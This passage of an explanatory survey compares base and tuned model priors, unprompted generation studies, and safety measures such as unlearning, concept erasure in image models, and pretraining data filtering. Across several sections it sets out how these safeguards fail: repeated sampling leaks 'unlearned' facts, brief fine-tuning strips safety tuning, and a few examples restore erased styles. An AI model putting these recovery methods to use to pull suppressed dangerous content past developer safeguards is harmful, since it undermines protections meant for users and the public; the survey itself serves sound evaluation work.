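Tasks unrelated to safety provide evidence against a strict version of this claim. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions at two sizes. They asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models chose numbers fairly evenly, but the tuned models' answers were heavily skewed toward 7, and the version tuned by Meta, Llama's developer, gave that answer most of the time. At rock-paper-scissors against an opponent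 that knew the model's probabilities, the larger base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, compared with 50 points for Meta's tuned version.

These changes go well beyond tone and format, but they are compatible with selection. The number 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so tuning amplified an existing preference. Under the reward formula, an answer with a base probability of 12 percent and a reward advantage of 2 rises to 50 percent at $b = 1$. However, not all the tuned versions used reinforcement learning, and the one trained only on example answers also had a milder form of the bias.

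Reasoning models pose a stronger challenge to the hypothesis. Sun and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning improved greatly through reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. One could still call this selection, because reward training only reweights answers that the base model might have given. But with $b = 1$, a reward advantage of 14 raises the probability of an answer from one in a million to 55 percent. After a change that large, it makes little practical difference whether training selected the ability or added it. The hypothesis is more useful for behaviour that is already fairly common in the base model, such as refusing.

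A related view is that a base model can write as many different characters, and tuning makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. Wolf and colleagues build on versions of this idea from Andreas and Nardo. In their mixture, tuning would lower the weight of the ill-behaved characters but leave the characters themselves unchanged. If so, after enough text from one character, the base and tuned models should both continue as that character, and the difference between them should fade. Qi and colleagues saw the difference fade in this way over the course of harmful answers.

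Other measurements suggest that tuning also changes the characters themselves. If tuning altered only their weights, $\beta$, which measures how much the characters differ, would stay the same. Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the tuned Llama 2 model than in the pretrained one. They conjecture that tuning may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt. Their estimate used a substitute for the ill-behaved character, so it may partly reflect how they trained that substitute.

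Some evidence suggests that the characters correspond to something inside the network. Wolf and colleagues found that LLaMA models represent positive and negative examples of a behaviour in separate clusters. However, a model could learn to tell polite text from rude text without containing a polite and a rude character. Any distribution can also be split into a mixture in many ways, so being able to write a model's output as a mixture of characters doesn't show that the model works that way.

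## What language models write with little or no prompt

Language models have no single equivalent of an image model's null prompt. Researchers who want text with as little prompting as possible have at least four choices:

- The start symbol alone, if the model has one. The output is a sample from the model's distribution over whole texts.
- Raw text without chat formatting, such as the first paragraph of an article. The model continues the document, so the paragraph largely determines the subject.
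- An empty user turn. The software supplies the markers that open and close the user's message, with nothing between them, and the model writes the assistant's reply.
- A topic-neutral opening, such as "Actually," which starts a text without naming a subject.

Even a minimal input affects what kind of text the model writes. Suppose a tuned model given only the start symbol writes a conversation half the time and some other document the other half, and that 2 percent of the conversations and 10 percent of the other documents are about religion. Then 6 percent of the texts it writes from the start symbol alone will be about religion, compared with 2 percent when the input starts a conversation and 10 percent when the input rules one out.

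None of these inputs recovers the base model's prior from tuned weights, because post-training changed the weights that held it. Sampling settings don't reverse the change either. West and Potts adjusted for temperature, which controls how even the token probabilities are, and the tuned models' random numbers were still skewed. When they asked for ten numbers in a row, the base models' sequences most often had three repetitions, as truly random ones do, while the tuned models' most often had none.

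Base and tuned models also treat raw text differently. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of existing texts. The base models continued the texts, but the tuned models tended to answer questions in them, summarise them or rate them, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue in the same style.

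### Topic-neutral openings

In February 2026, Kwon and Zou published a large collection of text that language models generated from topic-neutral openings without chat formatting (*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*). They drew 16,000 texts from each of sixteen tuned models, which came from four families and had 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. The 36 openings ranged from a single punctuation mark to "This article presents". A language model then labelled the subject of each text.

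The subjects ranged from archaeology to cooking, but each model family had clear preferences. Programming made up 27.1 percent of the texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and mathematics 24.6 percent. Together, the two subjects made up only 22.7 percent of Qwen's texts and 19.9 percent of DeepSeek's. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1 percent, and DeepSeek wrote about religion more often than the others did, at 4.6 percent. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou attribute to its training data.

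The openings influenced the subject somewhat. Those that sounded like the start of a research paper led more often to medicine and biology, while punctuation marks and phrases like "Actually," led mostly to mathematics and programming. The subject labels were approximate, since three labelling models agreed on only 63 percent of a large sample.

How often a model writes about a subject unprompted is a poor guide to its knowledge of that subject. Law accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the GPT-OSS texts, the lowest share of any model family, but Kwon and Zou note that GPT-OSS does not necessarily do worse on legal benchmarks. Finding little dangerous material in unprompted text would therefore not show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

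Some texts broke down into repetition. Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5 percent of the text. Overall, 6.8 percent of texts were degenerate, with rates of 1.9 percent for DeepSeek and 10.3 percent for Qwen. In over 96 percent of these cases, the repetition continued until the text reached its length limit.

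The repeated phrases suggest that tuning also affects text outside the chat format. Polite phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8 percent of Qwen's degenerate texts and 26.9 percent of GPT-OSS's. But such phrases are also common in ordinary emails, and the study had no base models for comparison, so its figures don't show how much of the models' behaviour came from post-training.

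Some repeated passages contained email addresses or links to social media accounts, at estimated rates of 0.78 percent for Llama and 0.35 percent for Qwen. Many of the links were invented, but one Llama text included Facebook and Instagram links that worked in January 2026. Researchers have extracted memorised training text from tuned models. Kwon and Zou didn't measure how often the texts were toxic or otherwise unsafe. They removed some texts with sensitive words before releasing the collection, so counting harmful texts in the public version would underestimate the rate.

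Chat formatting changes the results considerably. When Kwon and Zou put their openings into a chat, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted. Kwon and Zou also asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. With chat formatting, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to mirrors, architects and currencies. Removing the format therefore reveals some variety that it had hidden, but the answers still come from the tuned weights.

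### Closeness to the training data

One would expect unprompted text to resemble a model's training data more closely than prompted text does. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, using SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public pretraining data. For each generated passage, they searched the data for the passage closest in meaning, then divided the similarity score by a typical score for human-written text outside the data.

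In the unprompted condition, base models received an empty string and tuned models a neutral instruction such as "Generate a text". In the prompted condition, the models continued 1,000-token extracts from 1,210 human documents. Unprompted text was closer to the pretraining data than prompted text was, for the base and tuned versions of both model families. The similarity mostly fell as the compared passages got longer, so the models were not simply reciting whole documents.

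Davydov and colleagues attribute the result to unprompted generation sampling directly from the pretrained distribution. Their choice of prompts may also contribute, because the 1,210 documents came from a collection outside the pretraining data, and a continuation that stays on the subject of an unfamiliar document will have fewer close matches. For tuned models, "Generate a text" is a request, so the experiment doesn't show what those models write after a start symbol alone.

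### Requests written by the model

Given only the markers that open a user's turn, the model writes the user's message. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used this behavior to collect training data from two tuned Llama 3 models. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 3 million requests and the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 1 million. Each model then answered its own requests.

The requests were plausible and varied. Over half of those from the larger model were for information, and the next most common categories were creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. It is surprising that chatbots can write such requests, because developers often train them only on the assistant's replies and leave the user's messages out of the loss. Xu and colleagues found that the method works even for models trained this way, and they suggest that such models implicitly memorise what user requests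 look like.

The output is a distribution over conversations, so it differs from the base model's prior even more clearly than text generated from a start symbol does. It is useful for estimating how often a tuned model produces harmful material without being asked.

### How often unprompted text is harmful

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) published the best-known measurements of unprompted toxicity in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They generated 10,000 short texts from each of five early language models, using only a start symbol or its nearest equivalent as the prompt. They scored the texts with Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. In samples of 100 texts, the highest score averaged above 0.5 for every model. For most models, the highest score passed 0.9 within 1,000 texts.

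When GPT-2 wrote 25 texts without a prompt, at least one was toxic in 33 percent of trials. If the texts were independent, about 1.6 percent of individual texts were toxic. The 33 percent figure rose to 48 percent with non-toxic prompts and 88 percent with toxic ones. The figure for non-toxic prompts exaggerates the effect of ordinary prompting, because Gehman and colleagues made their prompts by cutting sentences in half and deliberately included many toxic sentences. Some non-toxic prompts were therefore the first halves of sentences with toxic endings.

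Toxicity scores are also imperfect. Perspective API tends to overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities, and its scores for 100 GPT-2 texts had a correlation of 0.65 with the researchers' judgements.

Later toxicity studies of tuned models mostly use prompts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that tuned models wrote less toxic text than their base versions, and that the rate was below 5 percent for some models given non-toxic prompts. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured toxicity after each stage of preference training and found a negligible net effect. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports relatively low toxicity for most models, with little difference between open and proprietary ones. None of these results covers a tuned model given only a start symbol.

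The *Magpie* data come closer. Xu and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies unsafe text, to check the conversations. The table shows how often it flagged them.

| Category | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised advice | 0.636% | 0.446% |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.073% | 0.049% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.038% | 0.014% |
| Intellectual property | 0.026% | 0.074% |
| Privacy | 0.022% | 0.015% |
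| All others | 0.078% | 0.055% |

In total, the classifier flagged 0.87 percent of the smaller model's conversations and 0.65 percent of the larger model's. Most of these were in the specialised advice category, which includes financial, medical and legal advice. About one in 2,600 of the smaller model's conversations was flagged in the weapons category.

These rates can't be compared directly with GPT-2's 1.6 percent, because the classifier detected different things and the texts were longer. They also cover only one answer to each request. Xu and colleagues drew the requests at random but generated the answers by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The rates therefore exclude any harmful answers that the models would have given less often.

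### Repeated sampling

Greedy decoding can make an edit look more thorough than it is. If a model refuses 95 percent of the time and gives an unwanted answer 5 percent of the time, greedy decoding will normally show only the refusal, but 128 random samples will almost certainly include the unwanted answer.

This matters for unlearning, which means editing a language model so that it no longer gives certain information. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a Llama 2 model that its developers had edited to forget Harry Potter. They sampled many answers to each question, counted those that contained the correct keyword, and used the count to compute an upper limit on the probability that the next answer would leak the information. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is 0.3 percent if none of 1,000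 answers leak and about 12 percent if 100 do. The model appeared to have forgotten the books under greedy decoding, but the limit was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions.

The same problem affects tests of safety tuning. Scholten and colleagues also gave harmful requests to three models, including Vicuna 7B and a tuned Mistral 7B. The sampled answers were consistently more toxic on average than the greedy ones.

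Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows with the number of draws. They generated $n = 200$ answers to each question and counted the number $c$ that leaked the information. The estimated chance of at least one leak in $k$ answers is then

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers picked at random from the 200 include no leaks. With two leaks among the 200, the estimate is 1 percent for $k = 1$ and 87 percent for $k = 128$.

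The table shows their results for a small Llama model trained on facts about invented authors. A second language model judged whether each answer implied the correct answer. Gradient difference trains the model against the unwanted answers and is meant to preserve the rest. NPO penalises the unwanted answers more gently, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO.

| Model | Leak in 1 draw | Leak in 128 draws |
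|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the retrained model's results weaken the table's support for this conclusion. This training did not include the facts, yet for 62.2 percent of the questions, at least one of the model's 128 answers counted as a leak. Some of these must be lucky guesses, for example at an author's profession, or mistakes by the judge. NPO exceeds this baseline by about 12 points, which is evidence of retained knowledge, while BLUR-NPO falls below it. Scholten and colleagues' claim that sampling retrieves most or all of the removed information needs the same kind of control.

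RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds to the training data any that leak the information being unlearned. The resulting model gives the correct answer much less often than one that never learned it. This is useful if the aim is to suppress the answer, but not if the aim is to match a model retrained without the information, which would sometimes guess correctly.

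Leakage also depends on the sampling settings chosen by whoever runs the software. For the invented authors, leakage hardly increased with more samples when the software removed most of the less likely tokens before choosing each token, even at a high temperature. It rose clearly when the software kept all the tokens. According to Reisizadeh and colleagues, once a model has produced the first token of a suppressed answer, it often produces the rest with high confidence. Removing less likely tokens can exclude that first token. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes plain random sampling among its recovery tests.

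### Whether unprompted sampling undoes safety tuning

All these leakage tests start from a question about the information. Repeating the question helps because the answer still has some probability after it. Leaving the question out makes a particular answer harder to obtain. Let $c$ be the opening of a chat up to the end of a harmful request, and $y$ a harmful answer. The probability that the model writes both without a prompt is

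$$p(c, y) = p(c)\; p(y \mid c)$$

A user who types a harmful request $c$ gets the harmful answer $y$ with probability $p(y \mid c)$. If the model would write this request once in a million texts and answer it harmfully once in a hundred attempts, the user needs about 100 samples with the request and 100 million without it. Unlike an edited image model, a language model can't have an unprompted distribution that contradicts its prompted answers. If it writes a harmful request itself, it is as likely to refuse as if a user had typed it.

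Sampling without a prompt can also produce harmful text outside a conversation, such as an article or a story, where safety tuning may have had less effect. But a model is still at least as likely to complete a particular text when given its beginning as to generate the whole text without a prompt. If tuned models are less safe outside the chat format, that weakness comes from the missing format, and leaving the subject out of the prompt as well makes a particular text less likely.

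Unprompted sampling is more useful to someone who would accept any harmful text than to someone who wants a specific answer. A chatbot may refuse a particular request almost every time, while nearly 1 percent of random conversations contain flagged material. However, most of the flagged material in the *Magpie* data was specialised advice, which is rarely what an attacker wants. Material in a category like weapons is much rarer, and a correct and useful answer to a specific question must be rarer still. An attacker would also have to find that answer among all the others.

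The method is also limited on a typical hosted chatbot, which puts every message into the chat format. Users can't sample from the start symbol or leave a user's turn open. They can send an empty message if the service accepts it, but the model then writes an assistant's reply. Kwon and Zou used released models partly because hosted services may add hidden instructions or alter the output.

People with the weights can use any of these inputs, but they also have more effective options. They can undo most of the safety tuning with a few steps of further training, as Qi and colleagues did, or use the base model if the developer has released it, as Meta has for Llama 3.1. Unprompted sampling is therefore a poor way to undo safety tuning. It can, however, help auditors find problems they didn't think to ask about, such as the working social media links in Kwon and Zou's study.

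## Edits and training choices that change the prior itself

To make a concept rarer in images generated without a prompt, an edit has to change the null prediction, the model's noise estimate for an empty prompt. A developer can also filter the concept out of the training data, leaving the model few or no examples to learn it from. Filtering also works for language models, where prompted and unprompted text come from the same distribution.

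### Redirecting the null prediction

*VisualErase*, which Xiang and colleagues published in October 2026, trains the prompted and null predictions toward the same concept-free picture. Each training pair has a source picture that shows the concept and a counterpart that keeps the scene but lacks the concept. For Van Gogh's style, the researchers used 100 source pictures with ten realistic counterparts each. For a celebrity, they replaced the face in 50 pictures, and for nudity they added clothing in 109.

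At each training step, the software adds noise $\epsilon$ to the source picture $x_{\text{src}}$, which gives the noisy image $x_t$. It then computes the noise prediction that would lead from this noisy image to the counterpart $x_{\text{ref}}$ instead of back to the source:

$$e^* = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} = \epsilon + \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,(x_{\text{src}} - x_{\text{ref}})$$

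The right-hand side follows from the formula for adding noise. The target is the true noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures, so the network learns to treat the brushwork as noise and remove it. Suppose a value is 0.5 in the source image and 0.2 in its counterpart, the noise is 0.1, and the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, and the target is (0.46 − 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. Removing that much noise gives (0.46 − 0.6 × 0.5) ÷ 0.8 = 0.2, the counterpart's value.

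With primes for the edited model, the loss for styles and celebrities is

$$0.5\,\lVert e'_c - e^* \rVert^2 + 0.5\,\lVert e'_u - e^* \rVert^2 + \lVert e'(x_t^{\text{ref}}) - e(x_t^{\text{ref}}) \rVert^2$$

The first two terms train the prompted and null predictions on the noisy source picture. The last term, a retention loss, keeps the edited model's prediction for the noised counterpart close to the original model's, using the source's prompt half the time and the empty prompt the other half.

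Training only the null prediction would not be enough for prompted images. In the example, the null prediction would rise to 0.5 while the prompted one stayed at 0.1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided prediction would be 0.5 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −2.5, which would push the image away from the realistic version. If both predictions reach 0.5, the guided prediction is 0.5 at any scale.

Xiang and colleagues tested the parts of the loss separately on Van Gogh's style. They measured recovery with TINA+, their text-free search for suitable starting noise, and used FID, where lower is better, to measure damage to ordinary images. The unedited model had a recovery rate of 76 percent and an FID of 14.0.

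| Training loss | Text-free recovery | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional only | 66% | 16.0 |
| Unconditional only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, with retention | 0% | 14.7 |

Each rate comes from 50 pictures, so the difference between 2 percent and 0 percent is one picture. The unconditional loss accounts for nearly all the resistance to this test. The table gives no recovery rates for prompted generation, so it doesn't show how much the conditional loss contributes there.

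The FID column shows that training the null prediction without a retention loss damaged ordinary images far more than training the prompted prediction did. Xiang and colleagues generated these images at a guidance scale of 7.5, where the null prediction has a weight of −6.5. Adding the retention loss removed most of the damage, which is possible because the null prediction also depends on the noisy image.

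The choice of weights also mattered. The next table uses the full loss throughout and adds the recovery rate for UDA, a test that searches for prompts.

| Weights trained | Text-free recovery | Prompt-search recovery | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 46% | 2% | 21.1 |
| All cross-attention projections | 2% | 0% | 17.4 |
| Self-attention | 0% | 6% | 14.2 |
| All attention | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
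| Everything outside cross-attention | 0% | 2% | 14.5 |

Many conditioning-level edits change only the key and value matrices, which seem poorly suited to changing the prior. Under the null prompt, the text vectors are always the same, so the edited matrices produce the same keys and values for every picture. Only the queries differ between a noisy Van Gogh and a noisy street scene, and this version does not change the query matrices. Training the remaining cross-attention projections gives the network more ways to respond to the picture, which probably explains the fall from 46 to 2 percent.

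Nudity was harder to remove, perhaps because it varies more than a single painter's style does. When Xiang and colleagues trained all the attention layers, the recovery rate was still 6.8 percent under their stricter judge. It fell to zero when they trained only the tenth of the weights outside cross-attention that most affected the loss. The edited model sometimes drew clothing and sometimes produced a blur like a censor's. They compared these settings on the same evaluation they used for the final result, so the zero may somewhat overstate how well the edit works.

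All the measurements come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three concepts, and five of the six authors also worked on TINA+. An independent test with other concepts and probes would be more convincing. The change to the null prediction should make the concept appear less often in random unprompted images, since a picture that starts to acquire Van Gogh's brushwork would lose it in later steps, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

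### The case for leaving the null prediction alone

By contrast, *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) preserves whatever share of the concept the prior had, because it penalises any drift in the null prediction. It divides the difference between the prompted and null predictions into four components and removes the one that changes with the wording but stays much the same across images.

They also added the drift penalty to seven earlier methods, a rare measurement of its effect. They erased everyday objects and used FID to compare the edited models' pictures of other objects with the original model's. With the penalty, FID fell for six methods and stayed the same for one. It fell from 26.0 to 19.9 for UCE, which rewrites the cross-attention matrices in one calculation, and from 21.9 to 14.9 for Ablating Concepts, which retrains the model to treat the concept as a more neutral one.

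The penalty weakened erasure for ESD, raising the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object from 9.2 to 15.2 percent, but strengthened it for Ablating Concepts, where the share fell from 12.4 to 7.2 percent. Holding the null prediction fixed therefore protects ordinary images without consistently weakening the edit when the model is given a prompt.

ESD's approach has also spread to image models that generate a picture as a sequence of tokens, the way a language model writes text. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) starts with the token scores that a frozen copy of the model produces without a prompt, and subtracts a multiple of the change that the concept's prompt causes in them. It then trains the edited model to match the result, but only when given the concept's prompt.

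A direct translation of ESD damaged the model before it erased anything, because it computed the prompted and unprompted scores from different half-finished pictures. Computing both from the same one solved this. In the Liquid model, the nudity rate on prompts designed to defeat erasure fell from 91.6 to 3.2 percent. The loss doesn't constrain what the edited model generates without a prompt.

### Reweighting images under every prompt

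TILDE, which George and colleagues published in July 2026, starts from a description of the distribution that the edited model should have. A penalty $E(x)$ measures how strongly an image shows the concept. Among all the distributions that keep the average penalty below a chosen limit, the target is the one closest to the original, as measured by KL divergence:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\, \exp(-\beta E(x))}{Z(c)}$$

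This is the formula for reward training with a penalty in place of the reward. $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Images without the concept keep their relative frequencies, so if landscapes were twice as common as portraits among those images, they still are.

In practice, the penalty depends on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The penalty is zero when an image's similarity to the concept's name is below a threshold, and it grows exponentially above the threshold. At one penalty strength that George and colleagues tried, an image 0.05 above the threshold keeps about 4 percent of its original weight, and an image 0.10 above keeps about 0.02 percent. The threshold protects images that only faintly resemble the concept. When George and colleagues removed it while erasing the cartoon character Pikachu, recognition of related characters fell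 from 76 to 8 percent.

The penalty applies to finished images, but a diffusion model works step by step. TILDE therefore introduces a weight $F(x_t, c)$, which is large if the remaining steps from a noisy image mostly lead to pictures without the concept. Each step of the edited model, written $p'$, should satisfy

$$\frac{p'(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)} = \frac{F(x_{t-1}, c)}{F(x_t, c)}$$

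Multiplying these ratios along a whole path cancels the intermediate weights and leaves $F(x_0, c)$ divided by the starting weight. Setting $F(x_0, c)$ to $\exp(-\beta E(x_0))$ then gives the target. The proof also requires the starting weight to be the same for all random noise, which is plausible for a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step but not for a deterministic one, where the starting noise determines the image.

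The unknown weights are too hard to compute, so training fits their gradients using small additions to the attention layers. George and colleagues acknowledge that a zero loss would not strictly guarantee the target distribution.

The table compares TILDE with three earlier methods, as judged by a vision-language model. "Erased" is the share of images without the concept, and "related" is the share in which neighbouring concepts are still recognisable.

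| Method | Objects: erased | Objects: related | Characters: erased | Characters: related | Styles: erased | Styles: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 74% | 58% | 97% | 36% | 55% | 81% |
| UCE | 62% | 87% | 92% | 57% | 29% | 93% |
| EraseFlow | 82% | 53% | 99% | 16% | 86% | 52% |
| TILDE | 97% | 72% | 99% | 64% | 88% | 76% |

The "characters" category includes real people, such as the actor Brad Pitt. TILDE erased at least as much as the other three methods in each category and did less damage to neighbouring concepts than EraseFlow. The two methods use related mathematics, but EraseFlow is designed only to make the concept's own prompt behave like a chosen safe prompt, while TILDE's target covers a whole population of prompts.

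George and colleagues don't say whether that population includes the null prompt (the empty string). They list prompts for the concept, related harmless prompts and general harmless prompts. Their proof determines the target only for prompts with nonzero probability in the population, so if the null prompt has zero probability, any response to it is consistent with the theory. By default, training uses a few dozen prompts that all name the concept, and all of the evaluation uses prompts. Because prompted and unprompted generation share the edited weights, the concept might also become rarer without a prompt, but this side effect would still need to be measured.

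If the edit included the null prompt, the edited unprompted distribution would no longer match the average of the edited prompted ones. In the earlier example with two captions, Van Gogh brushwork appears in 80 percent of images for the painting prompt, 1 percent for the street prompt and 8.9 percent without a prompt. Suppose $\beta E(x)$ is 5 for every image with the brushwork and zero for the rest. The formula then lowers the two prompted rates to 2.6 and 0.007 percent, which average to 0.27 percent when weighted by how often the prompts occur. Applied directly to the unprompted distribution, it gives 0.066 percent. The results differ because $Z(c)$ renormalizes each prompt separately, and the painting prompt, which loses the most probability, has its remaining images scaled up the most. This inconsistency is small compared with leaving the null prompt at 8.9 percent, since both results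 are low.

### Filtering image data

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the best-known released image model trained on filtered data. Its developers left out images that an automated classifier scored as likely to be unsafe. In the ESD tests by Gandikota and colleagues, it produced roughly half as many images with exposed body parts as version 1.4, although the two versions also differ in other ways, such as their text encoders.

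Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that current filters offer limited protection for closed models and none for released ones, and that they make models less general. One reason filters can fall short is that they miss images. The best of more than 20 automated detectors in the study found 94 percent of its target images, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions.

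If a filter removed 94 percent of a model's Van Gogh pictures and the style's share of the prior fell in proportion, someone sampling at random would need about 17 times as many images to find one in that style. The minimum correction to steer the model to the style would increase by only log 17, or 2.8, under Zhu's formula. For a concept with an original share of 0.5 percent, it would rise from 5.3 to 8.1.

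A perfect filter can still fail if the model can assemble the unwanted image from parts. For example, even if the filter removes every real advertisement showing a celebrity with a product, the model can combine separate pictures of the person and the product. To prevent this, the filter has to remove at least one of the two. In a hypothetical example from Bogen and colleagues, a model reconstructs Spiderman from spiders and comic-book art.

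Removing a broad category works better but makes the model less useful. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose developers filtered pictures of people out of its training data. The developers could not get the model to draw people with either harmful or harmless prompts, but few users would accept it in place of a general model.

Creţu and colleagues also propose measuring safeguards in general by the time needed to adapt the model plus the time needed to generate and check enough images to make success likely. For a hosted model, the number of images needed should be very large. Users can change the weights of a released model before generating images, so adapting it should take an effort comparable to training from scratch.

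Artistic styles fall far short of that standard. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image model on 9.1 million photographs after removing pictures whose captions or contents suggested art. They used the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 but replaced its CLIP text encoder with one trained only on text, because CLIP's training data included paintings. In a manual check of 10,000 images, they found 36 paintings before filtering and none afterwards, so the full dataset could still contain up to about 2,700. They estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on more than 191 million images containing artwork.

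They then trained a small adapter for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings. The adapted model imitated the styles well. In a user study, participants preferred its images for style over those Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the artist's name 76.2 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues observe that restricting the training data may therefore not be enough to protect an artist's style.

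The filtering did change what the model could do without further training. StyleAligned, which applies a reference picture's style without training the model, scored 0.47 on a measure of style similarity with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the photograph model. It worked poorly with the photograph model because it relies on the prior, which lacked art. The adapter scored 0.34, and it did not need art in the prior because it was trained on examples.

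This result also weakens the evidence from reviving an erased style with example pictures, because a model trained on almost no paintings can learn a style from a few dozen. The photograph model could serve as the control that TINA+ lacks, since it generates good images despite having almost no paintings in its training data. If TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style from it, the supplied picture would explain much of the recovery from edited models.

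### Filtering text data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of data filtering for language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without documents related to biological threats. For safety, they measured proxy knowledge, meaning knowledge of harmless facts related to dangerous ones.

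The filter had up to two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a blocklist and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This step needed little compute and cleared more than 90 percent of the data. In the two-stage version, a small text classifier then determined which of the remaining documents to remove. O'Brien and colleagues used only the blocklist for the main part of training, where it removed 8.4 percent of documents. For a final training stage with more specialised data, they compared the blocklist alone, which removed 9.4 percent, with the two-stage filter, which removed 5.0 percent. The classifier thus cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, which suggests that a blocklist alone can discard a lot of harmless science.

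The researchers started with a public multiple-choice test on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, only slightly below the 50 percent at which they stopped training their unfiltered model. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a second format in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others.

In the second format, the filtered models scored at chance and did not get noticeably worse on unrelated subjects. In multiple choice, filtering helped less than circuit breaking, which trains an existing model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

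Filtering was much more resistant to further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than any model protected only after pretraining, by an estimated factor of more than ten. Existing safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps. Ordinary training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge that remains in the weights, while filtering keeps the model from learning much of it in the first place.

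But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. In an open-book version of the test, each question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail this test too, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text used together.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person without the model could also use a search tool that can find the missing text. A hosted service can even benefit from the weakness by connecting the model to a specialised database only for trusted users.

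The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the subject, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with biological vocabulary, which helped them guess answers.

A model learned an artistic style from a few dozen paintings, but 300 million tokens did not fully restore a body of scientific knowledge. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but a likely reason is that a style consists of a few regularities that recur in every picture, whereas a model has to learn most facts separately. If so, filtering should protect best against content that depends on many specific facts, and least against content that a model can infer from general skills or a few examples.

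Harmful or toxic writing may be closer to a style. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al., 2025) is one of several projects that filtered such text, all using models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, according to O'Brien and colleagues. As of August 2025, some leading developers had also mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they measured the result.

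### Tags and distillation

A developer can also label unwanted text instead of removing it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) studies pretraining with quality tags. An automatic scorer rates the training text, and the developer puts a good or bad tag before each passage. The model learns to generate text that matches the tag, so the developer uses the good tag when generating text for users.

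The prior still contains both kinds:

$$p(x) = p(\text{good})\, p(x \mid \text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\, p(x \mid \text{bad})$$

Suppose 5 percent of the passages are bad and the scorer catches 90 percent of them without mislabelling any good ones. About 0.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 95.5) of the passages tagged good are then bad, so a model given the good tag should write bad text about that often. If the model chooses its own tag, the share is 5 percent. A filter using the same scorer would keep only the passages tagged good, so the filtered model should also write bad text about 0.5 percent of the time. But the tagged model has also learned from the passages tagged bad, and anyone who controls the sampling can make it write similar text with a single token.

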